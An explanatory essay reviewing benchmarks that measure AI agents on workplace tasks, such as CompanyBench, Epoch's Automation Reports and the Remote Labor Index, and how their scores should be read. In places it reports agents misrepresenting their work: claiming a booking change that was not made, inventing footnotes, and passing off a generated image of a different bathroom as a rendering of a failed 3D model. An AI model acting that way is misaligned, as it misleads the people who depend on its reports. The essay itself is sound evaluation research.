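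*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. It presents this as an alternative to choosing work by its economic value. Reporters most wanted AI to take over checking facts against source material. A GDPval task for reporters supplies a packet of sources and requires an edited article, whereas JobBench's version requires the agent to compare water-quality data across several years, identify the communities at risk and prepare a package of editorial material.

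The comparison is a little unfair to GDPval, which has about 30 tasks for each occupation. Li and colleagues also used total wages to rank the occupations that workers were willing to automate, so economic value still shaped the selection. More broadly, they claim that tests like theirs will steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them, but an employer can cut jobs by automating tedious duties just as well as enjoyable ones.

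To check that tasks were fair, Li and colleagues ran several agents on each one and kept it only if the runs together met more than 90% of its scoring criteria. This removes impossible criteria, but it also removes tasks that a professional could do and no current agent can. Claude Opus 4.7 got the top score, and newer models may well do better.

Surge AI's DAYJOB: Tax relies most on the agent to work out what the job is. It has 50 assignments and 1,789 files, including a photograph of a handwritten receipt. In one case, the client believes his industrial silo company operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log shows crews working in five states, so the company may owe taxes in all five. Nobody asks the agent to look for this. In the Anna's condo case, OpenAI's Astra missed the deadline in all five attempts and Anthropic's Opus found it in all five, so the difference probably wasn't just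 luck.

Fair criteria for unrequested advice are hard to write. A good adviser warns Anna about the deadline but doesn't send her a list of every tax rule that might affect a condo. If the criteria only reward warnings, an agent can gain marks by adding more, so the criteria also need to penalise advice that makes the important point hard to find.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads DAYJOB: Tax with 10.8%, although Mercor lists the same model at 75.5% on APEX-Agents. Surge AI's incomplete requests may explain some of the difference, but the two tests also differ in subject, files and scoring. DAYJOB: Tax requires an agent to meet at least 95% of the criteria, while APEX-Agents requires it to meet every criterion but has only about four per task. To find out how much the incomplete requests matter, Surge AI would have to rerun its assignments with the missing instructions added.

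### The parts of a job left out

Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers before writing their tasks. Core activities, such as building a financial model or reviewing a contract, took up only 47% of their time. The rest went to communication, meetings, administration, learning and unproductive time. Agents may not need some of that time, but people often learn the purpose of their work in meetings.

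GDPval excludes tasks that depend on conversations between people, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge. OpenAI adds that the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can improve its work over several drafts. APEX-Agents and JobBench also give the agent a single request and nobody to ask about it. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and another test of digital work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

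A longer test could include some of what is missing. *The Agent's First Day* describes TraineeBench, in which an agent new to a workplace gets a stream of tasks with different priorities and has to learn from experience. Leading agents did badly, particularly at exploring and continuing to learn. An evaluator could similarly follow Pellwick's web editor for a month to see whether an agent that once put a former customer on the page checks the records the next time.

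Long relationships are harder to recreate. After three years of working with Gwen, the web editor may know that "before thursday" means Wednesday lunchtime and that Gwen never reads past the first line of a message. A client may tell a trusted tax adviser about a divorce months before any document mentions it. Evaluators can write such facts into a profile, but then the agent gets them without having to build the relationship.

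Job-like tasks also lack the accountability of a real job. A tax adviser who signs an incorrect return can lose the client, pay a penalty or face a lawsuit. Nothing comparable happens to an agent that fails DAYJOB: Tax. If a firm gives the same work to an agent, an employee still has to sign the return and answer for any mistakes.

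## Scoring work that has no single right answer

Two good web editors could send Gwen different drafts of Pellwick's sales page, and she might be happy with either. A grader has to accept both but reject a draft that names a former customer. Evaluators can check the records the agent changed, check the files it produced, mark the work against a list of criteria, or ask whether an employer would accept it. Many tests combine several of these methods.

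### The employee's work as an answer key

An archive often contains what an employee did when the task first came up, but this is an unreliable standard for marking agents because the employee may have been wrong, as Pellwick's web editor was about Quillmere.

Even when an employee's work is good, it is usually only one of several good answers. One support manager might offer an angry customer a refund and another might offer a replacement, but a grader using an answer key that lists only the refund would mark the replacement wrong. The employee may also have known about a phone call that left no record, or had only an hour to write a report that needed a day.

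The employee's original work still shows what kind of document the company wanted and which files the employee relied on, and later complaints and corrections help show whether the work was any good. Evaluators can also mix it in with the agents' work and have graders score it without knowing who produced it. If the employee's work fails, either the employee made a mistake or the criteria are too strict, and evaluators should find out which before they test any agents.

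### Checking records and files

Some tasks should leave a company's records in a definite state. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and tells the guest it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty.

ThinkingBox, Microsoft's software for running such tests, compares the final database with the expected one. The request for a quiet room must be on the booking, and the support ticket must show the right outcome. Because the comparison covers the whole database, it also catches an agent that changes another guest's booking. A language model then checks only whether the agent told the guest that a quiet room was subject to availability, since the database can't show this.

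The order of the agent's steps usually doesn't matter. If the test required the agent to open the guest's profile before changing the booking, it would fail an agent that sensibly skipped the profile.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used ThinkingBox to test models on 507 tasks at five made-up organisations, including a retailer and a car insurer. An attempt passes only if it passes every check:

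result = check 1 × check 2 × … × check m, where each check is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

In about 80% of failed attempts, on average across 14 models, the agent didn't recover from a software error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, it successfully changed a record but made the wrong change. A grader could easily miss this if the agent's final message sounded confident.

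Checking only the final state misses what happened on the way. An agent that charges a customer twice and then refunds one payment leaves the right balance but annoys the customer. A pass-or-fail score also hides how bad a failure was. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* points out that a programming agent gets the same zero for a small syntax error as for deleting a whole branch of the code. Graders need the record of the agent's actions to tell these cases apart. Such problems aren't rare. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) reports safety failures in 15.7% of attempts across 12 models and 53,100 runs.

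Documents need different checks. Zhong and colleagues use software to confirm that each file in EnterpriseClawBench, their test built from employees' requests, has the right type, opens properly and contains no error messages or unfilled placeholders. These checks are reliable and easy to run, but both good and mediocre work pass them. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.963 on the checks and GPT-5.5 scored 0.959, but a model grader gave Haiku 0.666 for its text and GPT-5.5 0.813. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.817 on the checks and 0.383 for its text.

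### Rubrics graded by experts

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader marks one by one, like those for Pellwick's sales page. This lets different drafts pass and shows where an agent went wrong.

Good criteria are specific enough for two graders to agree. *AA Briefcase Lite*, a public sample from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, includes a report on how New Zealand farms house their hens. One criterion requires the regulator's own names for the housing systems. A report fails if it calls free-range farms "pasture-raised" or barn systems "aviary". The names matter because a buyer checking whether a farm meets the rules would want the legal category.

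Experts are the best judges of whether an argument holds up. A pharmacist may notice that a shelf-life estimate relies on the wrong batch of test results, which a general reader would miss. But RAND, a research organisation, describes expert grading as slow and expensive. Experts also disagree, so a test that uses one expert per task can't separate the quality of the work from that person's taste.

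Rubrics cover only what their writers thought of. An agent could meet every criterion for the sales page and still claim an award that Pellwick never won. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes a remedy from the company's separate test of legal work. Graders check each document against its sources and give no credit if it contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets the whole rubric.

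### Rubrics graded by a model

A model can apply the same rubric to thousands of documents for much less money than human graders can. However, RAND warns that model graders can be biased, easily thrown off and at odds with experts' grades, particularly in specialised fields. Evaluators therefore need to compare a model's grades with people's before relying on the model.

Zhong and colleagues did this for 48 pieces of work, 24 graded as text and 24 graded from images of pages, slides or spreadsheets. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and the people rank the work in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

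| Type of work | People's average score | Model's average score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.476 | 0.504 | 0.79 |
| Visual | 0.666 | 0.492 | −0.26 |

The text result is encouraging. On visual work, the model gave much lower scores than people did and, if anything, tended to rank work higher when people liked it less. The visual correlation is based on only 24 cases, and its rough 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 0.16, so the model's ranking may have been unrelated to theirs. The audit does not support using that model to rank slides.

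Using a second model to check the first would not have revealed the problem, because two models can share preferences that people don't have. When Zhong and colleagues had another model grade the visual work from their main experiment, its scores correlated at 0.87 with the first model's.

An audit can also improve a grader. Snorkel AI, which sells evaluation software, says that its customer Rox built a model to grade automated sales emails and found that the grader agreed with human experts only about 75% of the time. With a revised grader, Rox found that the email system used the wrong name for the recipient about 11% of the time.

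### Comparing two pieces of work

Graders sometimes find it easier to choose the better of two reports than to give either one a mark. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test that uses both methods. A rubric covers facts and instructions, while graders compare pairs of submissions on the quality of their analysis and presentation. According to Kira's *What is AA-Briefcase?* (2026), the graders at launch were three models from different developers. That should reduce favouritism towards any one developer's models, but all three could still share a weakness in judging slides.

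Artificial Analysis combines the results into an Elo score, a type of rating best known from chess. On the usual scale, a model's expected share of wins against a rival is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rival's score − model's score) ÷ 400)).

Claude Sonnet 5.5 now leads AA-Briefcase with 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781. A 15-point lead would mean winning about 52% of comparisons, so the top two are practically level. This percentage is approximate because the score also includes rubric results.

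Elo scores are good for deciding which model to try first but, like Epoch AI's index, they don't show whether an employer would accept that model's work.

### Whether an employer would accept the work

The most direct test is to give the work to the person who would have to use it. Acceptance can depend on things that automated tests leave out. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites a study in which the maintainers of several software projects would have rejected half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. They objected to fixes that broke the project's conventions, damaged other code or didn't solve the problem. Epoch AI similarly judged agents by the standard it expects of its own staff. The best models scored 65%, and it would still have sent work back.

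A simple yes or no wastes much of what a reviewer knows. It's better to ask what needs changing and how long that would take. Suppose a report takes an employee 60 minutes to write and ten minutes to check, and 40% of the agent's reports need 30 minutes of repairs:

time saved = 60 − 10 − 0.4 × 30 = 38 minutes per report.

If the repairs took two hours, the employee would save only two minutes.

Employers can also accept bad work. Gwen might approve a page that gives the number of clinics as 1,400 because she has no reason to recount them, and a neat layout could make her less likely to check. Her approval would be good evidence about tone and usefulness, but the customer records are much better evidence about that figure. Standards also differ between employers, so it helps to have several people review each piece of work without knowing whether a person or an agent produced it.

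### Why averages mislead

After graders mark every criterion, evaluators must combine the results. The criterion pass rate is the share of criteria that the work meets. The complete pass rate is the share of attempts that meet every required criterion. An agent can have a high criterion pass rate and still have a low complete pass rate.

Suppose a task has ten criteria and an agent meets each one 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of meeting all ten is

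0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

Failures at work are often related, though. An agent that never finds the customer records will get the number of clinics wrong and also miss that Quillmere has left. The same 90% can therefore correspond to very different complete pass rates.

| How the agent fails | Criterion pass rate | Complete pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| It misses exactly one criterion in every attempt | 90% | 0% |
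| It misses each criterion independently | 90% | 35% |
| It misses all ten in 5% of attempts, and its other failures are independent | 90% | 55% |
| It misses all ten in 10% of attempts and none in the rest | 90% | 90% |

When failures cluster in a few bad attempts, more of the others are complete. An employer would much prefer the agent in the last row to the one in the first, especially if the bad attempts are easy to recognise.

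Revenue Bench, a test of sales work, shows how large the difference can be. Rox, which sells AI agents for sales teams, built the test with Snorkel AI and announced it on 3 December in *Leading AI agents fully complete fewer than a third of sales tasks* (2026). The test's 36 tasks are fictional, but sales experts checked them for realism. Each task gives the agent an informal request, messages, company policies and a customer database that changes while the agent works.

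Most leading models averaged about 85% to 91%, but the leading systems fully completed only about 30% of the tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026). Ten of the 49 models never completed one. If a model averages 88% and completes 30% of its tasks, its average on the others is

(88 − 30) ÷ 70 ≈ 83%.

Much of the unfinished work was therefore probably close to complete. A serious mistake, such as quoting the wrong price or revealing confidential information, reduces the score for the whole task to zero. If the averages include those zeros, a model averaging 88% made such mistakes on at most 12% of tasks. That is encouraging, but a sales manager would still have to check every task to find the mistakes.

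The results also varied by type of work. Models did well at preparing for meetings and forecasting, but completed almost none of the sales development and revenue operations tasks. A firm that wanted help only with meeting notes would learn little from the overall 30%.

When AA-Briefcase launched in June, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey spent months building the benchmark's four projects, which contain nearly 2,000 files. Artificial Analysis keeps the files private, but they aren't a real company's archive.

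The 3% complete pass rate on AA-Briefcase has a different explanation from Revenue Bench's 30%. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that depended only on the request, and about 40% of those that required five or more files. A low complete pass rate is unsurprising at these rates, because even an agent with a 50% chance of meeting each criterion would meet five independent criteria only 3% of the time. The current leaderboard includes newer models but ranks them by Elo score, so it doesn't show how far the 3% has risen.

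Programming tests can show the same gap. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes a simulated software company where the two best models passed about 63% of the tests that checked whether their changes worked, but completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Each assignment came with 26 simulated colleagues, whose requirements sometimes conflicted.

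Complete pass rates can also mislead, because they fall as evaluators add criteria, even if the work is no worse. An agent that meets each criterion 90% of the time would complete 66% of tasks with four independent criteria and 12% of tasks with 20. APEX-Agents has few criteria per task, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from a test that has dozens.

Faulty criteria also do more damage. Suppose 2% of criteria wrongly reject good work, and each task has 20:

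share of tasks with at least one faulty criterion = 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

On a third of the tasks, no agent could get full marks, although the faults would lower the criterion pass rate by only about two points. A complete pass rate is most useful when it covers only mistakes that would make the work unusable. Graders can report smaller faults, such as an untidy heading, separately.

### Repeating the same task

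A single run can also mislead, because agents vary from one attempt to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* examined 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming tasks. The score from a single run of the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. A new model that leads by two points after one run may not be better.

Running each task more times makes the average pass rate more precise and shows whether the agent is consistent. Li and colleagues ran every ThinkingBox task 20 times, starting from the same records each time. They used the average pass rate to estimate how often one attempt succeeds, and also counted the tasks that a model passed at least once and those it passed all 20 times.

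| Model | Average pass rate | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on average, but Opus 5 was consistent on nearly twice as many tasks. A hotel could therefore hand over more of its booking changes to Opus 5, as long as it can identify the kinds of task that Opus 5 always gets right.

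GPT-5.4's average pass rate of 65.4% doesn't show that some tasks were easy for it and others nearly impossible. It passed all 20 attempts on 128 of the 507 tasks and failed all 20 on 45. With the same 65.4% chance of passing on every task, it would have passed all 20 attempts on only 0.02% of them.

GPT-5.4 passed 91.1% of the tasks at least once, and Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.4%. As with the APEX-Agents results for eight attempts, these figures matter only if someone checks every attempt. At a hotel, someone would also have to undo the failed ones. ThinkingBox restores the database after each attempt, but at a real hotel that wouldn't undo the effect on a guest who already knew an agent had cancelled her room.

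The 20-run results come from small, invented databases with 72 to 231 rows per organisation. A real company's data warehouse would give an agent many more chances to go wrong. But a badly written task can make a good agent look inconsistent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* found that errors and ambiguities in an airline customer-service test had understated by nearly 50% leading agents' ability to succeed five times in a row.

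Repetition is also expensive when tasks are long. Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task on AA-Briefcase, so running all 91 tasks 20 times would cost over $56,000 for one model. Evaluators with less money could repeat only a random sample of tasks, which would at least show whether the model's results vary much between runs.

### Comparing agents with people

A score of 60% might be poor or excellent, depending on how well people do. Evaluators can measure this by giving people the same records and time limit as the AI and scoring them by the same criteria. They have to choose whether to test people who know the company or outsiders.

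METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, has evidence on how much this choice matters. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. To see whether the results held on more realistic work, METR also tried five recent problems from its own software. It timed both the people who maintained the code and outside contractors who had never worked on it.

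The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* notes that the models' results on these problems matched METR's other findings only when the researchers used the contractors' times. Suppose a problem takes a maintainer 30 minutes and a contractor five hours. A model that solves half of such problems has a time horizon of 30 minutes based on the maintainer's time and five hours based on the contractor's.

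Five problems are too few to give a precise ratio, and the models in that comparison are very old. But the gap between the two groups of people doesn't depend on the models, and a similar gap probably exists in other office jobs. Pellwick's web editor, for example, knows where to find the rule for counting clinics, while a freelancer might spend an hour looking for it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone already familiar with the project might need much less time.

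A company should compare an agent with the people who would otherwise do the work. Those are outsiders if the alternative is a freelancer, and insiders if the agent would take over work from the company's own staff.

Insiders can be hard to test fairly because they may remember how the original problem ended, an answer that evaluators hid from the agent. Staff from another team are less likely to remember it, but they also know less about the work. If the company has closed, its former employees may have forgotten where things were.

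Outsiders learn about a company as they work for it. If a freelancer takes four hours over her first task at Pellwick and one hour over her fifth, an average of the five times hides what she learned, so evaluators should report the times in order. Agents often get no chance to learn this way. On AA-Briefcase, for example, tasks from the same project share files, but the agent starts each one without its earlier work.

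METR (2026) explains that it left failed human attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. That is reasonable if someone's computer crashed, but if people gave up because the task was too hard, the remaining times would make it look easier than it was.

Human scores would also make the strictest results easier to interpret. Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of AA-Briefcase's tasks, but Artificial Analysis's launch article compares models only with one another. If experienced consultants met every criterion on 90% of the tasks, 3% would be a very poor result. If they did so on only 10%, the criteria might be stricter than most employers' standards.

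## What models achieve on real company work

Two of the best-known tests of agents on real work have a human standard. Epoch AI grades models against what it expects of its own staff, and the Remote Labor Index compares models' work with what a paid freelancer delivered. CompanyBench is closer to ordinary company work because agents use the company's own archive, but its published scores cover only models, not people.

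### CompanyBench

Ma and colleagues took each CompanyBench task from an assignment in the financial technology firm's archive, such as a Jira ticket or a Slack message. The tasks range from quick analyst jobs to executive projects lasting many months. Agents deliver their work much as an employee would, by posting a summary in Slack, filing a ticket or issuing a decision that others can act on.

The published results are complete pass rates on 64 hard tasks. Each model attempted every task ten times, and an attempt succeeded only if it passed every required check.

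| Model | Successful attempts | Approximate number out of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.4% | 284 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.9% | 230 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.3% | 117 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash rarely got everything right, usually because it didn't make the required updates in Slack or Jira.

A rate of 44.4% could mean that GPT-5.5 passed about 28 of the tasks every time and never passed the others, or that it passed every task four or five times out of ten.

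The difference affects how far to trust the ranking. If all 640 attempts were independent, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's score would be about 4 points. If a model always passed or always failed each task, repeating the task ten times would add no information, and the margin would be about 12 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between. GPT-5.5's lead of 8.5 points is therefore decent evidence that it was better at these 64 tasks, but weaker evidence that it would be better at another 64 from the same firm.

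The scores date from August 2026, and current models would probably score higher. The four models in the announcement didn't include Claude Fable 5, which had already scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index in July. Ma and colleagues plan to keep testing new models, but no CompanyBench scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra appear to be public.

The mistakes may be more useful to know than the scores. Ma and colleagues found four that were common to Claude, GPT and Gemini models:

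1. Guessing instead of reading. The agent doesn't look for the right documentation in Slack or Confluence, a program for shared documents. It guesses which tables and columns to use and how to do the analysis.
2. Chasing documents that don't exist. The agent keeps looking for an official source for a figure until its search budget runs out.
3. Adding filters that nobody requested. The agent "improves" a simple database query with extra conditions that exclude valid records.
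4. Stopping before the hand-over. The agent works out a figure, replies with it, and never posts the Slack message or files the ticket that the task requires.

Unrequested filters are probably the hardest of these errors for an employer to notice. Suppose a manager asks how many transfers customers started in March, and the database lists 10,000. An agent might assume she means successful transfers, filter out the rest, and report 9,400. The query runs without an error and the number looks plausible, so the mistake could go unnoticed until somebody compares it with another report.

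Guessing and searching too long for documentation are opposite mistakes, so a simple instruction may not fix both. Telling an agent to check the documentation before every query should reduce guessing, but it could make the agent search longer for a rule that nobody wrote down. A good analyst would look in the likely places, then make a sensible assumption and tell the manager.

The missing hand-over should be easier to fix, because some of those agents had done the analysis correctly. A harness could prevent a run from ending until the ticket exists. Ma and colleagues don't say in their announcement how often each mistake occurred, so it is hard to guess how much this would raise the scores.

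### The Epoch Automation Reports

Anson Ho's attempt to automate his own job in February 2026 gave Epoch AI a small trial of its method. He chose three tasks:

- Claude Code built a working copy of a website for Epoch's economic model of automation, which has more than forty parameters. Many of its predictions differed widely from the original's, and some features were missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about a forecasting survey. Its first draft left out some of the survey's questions. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in total, Ho would still have preferred to start again.
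- ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text of an article to the publishing site Substack but made up the footnotes.

Ho estimated a 5% to 10% chance that AI would do each task to his satisfaction by the end of 2026. The dates by which he gave it a 50% chance ranged from late 2027 to early 2029.

The Epoch Automation Reports expanded this to 11 tasks in five areas, and people graded the work by hand. In the October results from Hong and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, each meeting 65% of the criteria.

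The leading models were good at coding and data analysis but worse at designing experiments and interpreting the results. Mantell and Stewart add that open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

In November, Hong tested six models, including two new ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2's index score of 174 is a record, so a model roughly level with it isn't weak overall, despite Astra's lower score on Epoch's work. There were signs of the same pattern in October, when GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but level with it on Epoch's tasks.

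A 17-point lead is large, but it comes from few tasks. Suppose the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, the 95% interval would be

17 ± 2.2 × 25 ÷ √11 ≈ 17 ± 17 points.

The true lead could then be anywhere from almost zero to 34 points. Fable 5.2 is probably better at Epoch's work, but a few repeated runs would show whether its lead is as big as it looks.

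Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor. That is below its standard for employees, but it could still save money if a contractor would otherwise do the work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a concern if a model is to check its own report.

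### Why 65% of the criteria isn't 65% of a job

Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier criteria. For example, models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into runnable experiments. Suppose a research report takes an employee ten hours and is graded on 20 criteria. Thirteen cover work such as fixing code, labels and layout, which takes her one hour. The other seven cover designing the experiment and interpreting its results, which takes nine. An agent that meets only the thirteen easier criteria would score 65%, even though they account for just 10% of the employee's time.

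Even that 10% may be worthless if the rest is wrong. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment used too low a limit on response length, so it had to be rerun before anyone could use its charts or conclusions.

A job also involves more than its listed tasks. Epoch AI gives its podcast as an example. Staff have mostly prepared for it by writing questions in advance. Even if a model learns to write better questions, staff still have to understand the guest's answers and think of good follow-ups during the recording. Once AI can do his three tasks, Ho therefore expects to spend more of his time on whatever AI still does badly, rather than lose his job right away.

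An agent that meets 65% of the criteria can still be useful, because an employee may welcome a rough draft or a working data tool even if it takes an hour to fix. Epoch's percentages don't measure this benefit because they leave out how long the fixes take.

The removal of a task makes the scores harder to follow over time. Epoch dropped its basic chart task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it. This is sensible for a test of what models still can't do, but it pulls the average down whenever models improve enough to finish a task. Suppose a model scores 100% on four of 11 tasks and averages 55% on the other seven:

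average before removal = (4 × 100 + 7 × 55) ÷ 11 ≈ 71%.

If Epoch then removed the four finished tasks, the same model would score 55%. A reader who saw only the two averages might think the model had got worse.

It is also less surprising that models fail every remaining task, because Epoch removed one that they could do. The November result still wasn't guaranteed, because Fable 5.2 might have succeeded where Fable 5.1 had failed. Epoch could avoid the confusion by keeping a score for the original list and reporting how many tasks it has retired. The retired tasks are arguably the better measure of automation, because they are the ones staff can stop doing.

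### The Remote Labor Index

A research group such as Epoch does unusual work and holds it to high standards. The Remote Labor Index instead uses freelance projects that many clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, developed the index.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* collected projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and cut an initial 550 to 240. Each project includes the client's written brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the freelancer delivered. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web design. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median fee was $200. The index excludes physical work, projects that take a long time to evaluate, and anything that requires talking to the client.

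Three human graders compare each piece of the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between graders, but this is less impressive than it sounds if nearly all the work is bad. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree

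0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94%

of the time. The figure appears to date from the index's launch, when the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Agreement on newer models' work would be more informative, because more of it is close to acceptable.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three newer models:

| Agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
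|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, but both organisations now list 15.8%. The five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance. Fable 5's 18-project lead is probably not due to chance, although it also had more money to spend.

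Some of the rise since launch comes from better working conditions. The early agents could spend up to $30 on each project. In the July tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could spend $50, and Fable 5, which costs more to run, could spend $150. All three had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A separate agent also acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The researchers found that this improved the results, but they didn't rerun the older models under the same conditions, so it's unclear how much of the sixfold increase is due to the models.

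The budgets also matter to a client. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, the runs needed to get one acceptable result would cost

$150 ÷ 0.158 ≈ $950,

including the failures. That is more than the average freelancer's fee of $633. The true cost is lower because the researchers set the limit high enough for most runs to finish below it. A client could also use agents only for the kinds of work they do best. In the early tests, these included sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval.

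Project length is a poor guide to which work to give to AI. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That holds fairly well for programming, but on the Remote Labor Index, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. A professional may quickly transcribe a piece of music that current models can't, while models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours.

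The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human graders with an agent that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. The researchers set the grading agent's threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work from four older agents, as the human graders had. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as much as the human graders did.

One architecture project shows how an automated grader might go wrong. GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom as a 3D model and produce realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a different-looking bathroom. A grader would have to open the 3D file to catch this, and agents are still bad at using 3D software. The automated grader ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could help track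 progress between rounds of human grading. But a threshold that matched people's judgements on old AI models was far too generous for new ones.

### Where agents go wrong

The three tests give agents different opportunities to fail, so a mistake that is common in one may hardly be possible in another.

| Failure | CompanyBench | Epoch's tasks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Guessing which tables to use, or searching for documents that don't exist | Failing to pick up the house style from examples | Less searching to do, because each project comes with its files |
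| Judgement | Adding plausible filters that exclude valid records | Mistaking a faulty setup for a finding, or crowding a chart | Work of amateur quality |
| Hand-over | Finishing the analysis without posting it or filing the ticket | Copying an article to Substack with invented footnotes, in the February trial | Cutting videos short, or delivering missing or corrupt files |

Of the three, only CompanyBench requires agents to search a company's whole archive, and two of the four common mistakes agents make on it concern that search. This fits the results from PharmaCo, where agents did worse mainly because they didn't find the right files. The Remote Labor Index shows that supplying the files isn't enough, since agents there still fail more than four projects in five.

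Models show bad judgement in all three tests, and the resulting work tends to look finished. A busy manager can miss the problem with a filtered total, a confident research finding or an attractive picture of a bathroom, whereas a missing ticket is obvious to the person waiting for it.

Agents can leave work unfinished for different reasons. An agent that posts a number in the wrong place can do the job but has skipped a step, so a reminder could help. A reminder probably wouldn't help an agent that delivers eight seconds of a one-minute video, because it may not be able to make the rest.

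When the Remote Labor Index launched, Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, incomplete deliverables in 35.7%, technical or file problems in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%, such as a house whose design changed between views. These add up to more than 100% because a project can fail in several ways. The agents in that analysis are now very old, so the mix has probably changed. In a newer example, Fable 5's 3D model of an engagement ring was far better than earlier agents' work, but a close look at the prongs holding the stone showed that it wasn't professional quality.

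Agents in all three tests also seem bad at recognising when their work isn't good enough. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their output, so it added the agent that acts as a client. This may work less well if both agents have the same preferences. Models in Epoch's tests preferred their own work to better human work, so a model from another developer, or a person, would be a safer reviewer.

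### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The scores of 82%, 44.4% and 15.8% measure different things, so they don't show that AI is good at research, mediocre at financial operations and poor at freelance design.

| | CompanyBench | Epoch's tasks | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 64 hard tasks from one company | 11 tasks from one research group in October | 240 freelance projects |
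| What the percentage counts | Attempts that pass every required check | Criteria met, on average | Projects that a reasonable client would accept |
| Attempts | Ten per task | One per task | One final version, after revisions |
| Top score | GPT-5.5, 44.4% | Claude Fable 5.2, 82% | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% |
| Date | August 2026 | November 2026 | July 2026 |

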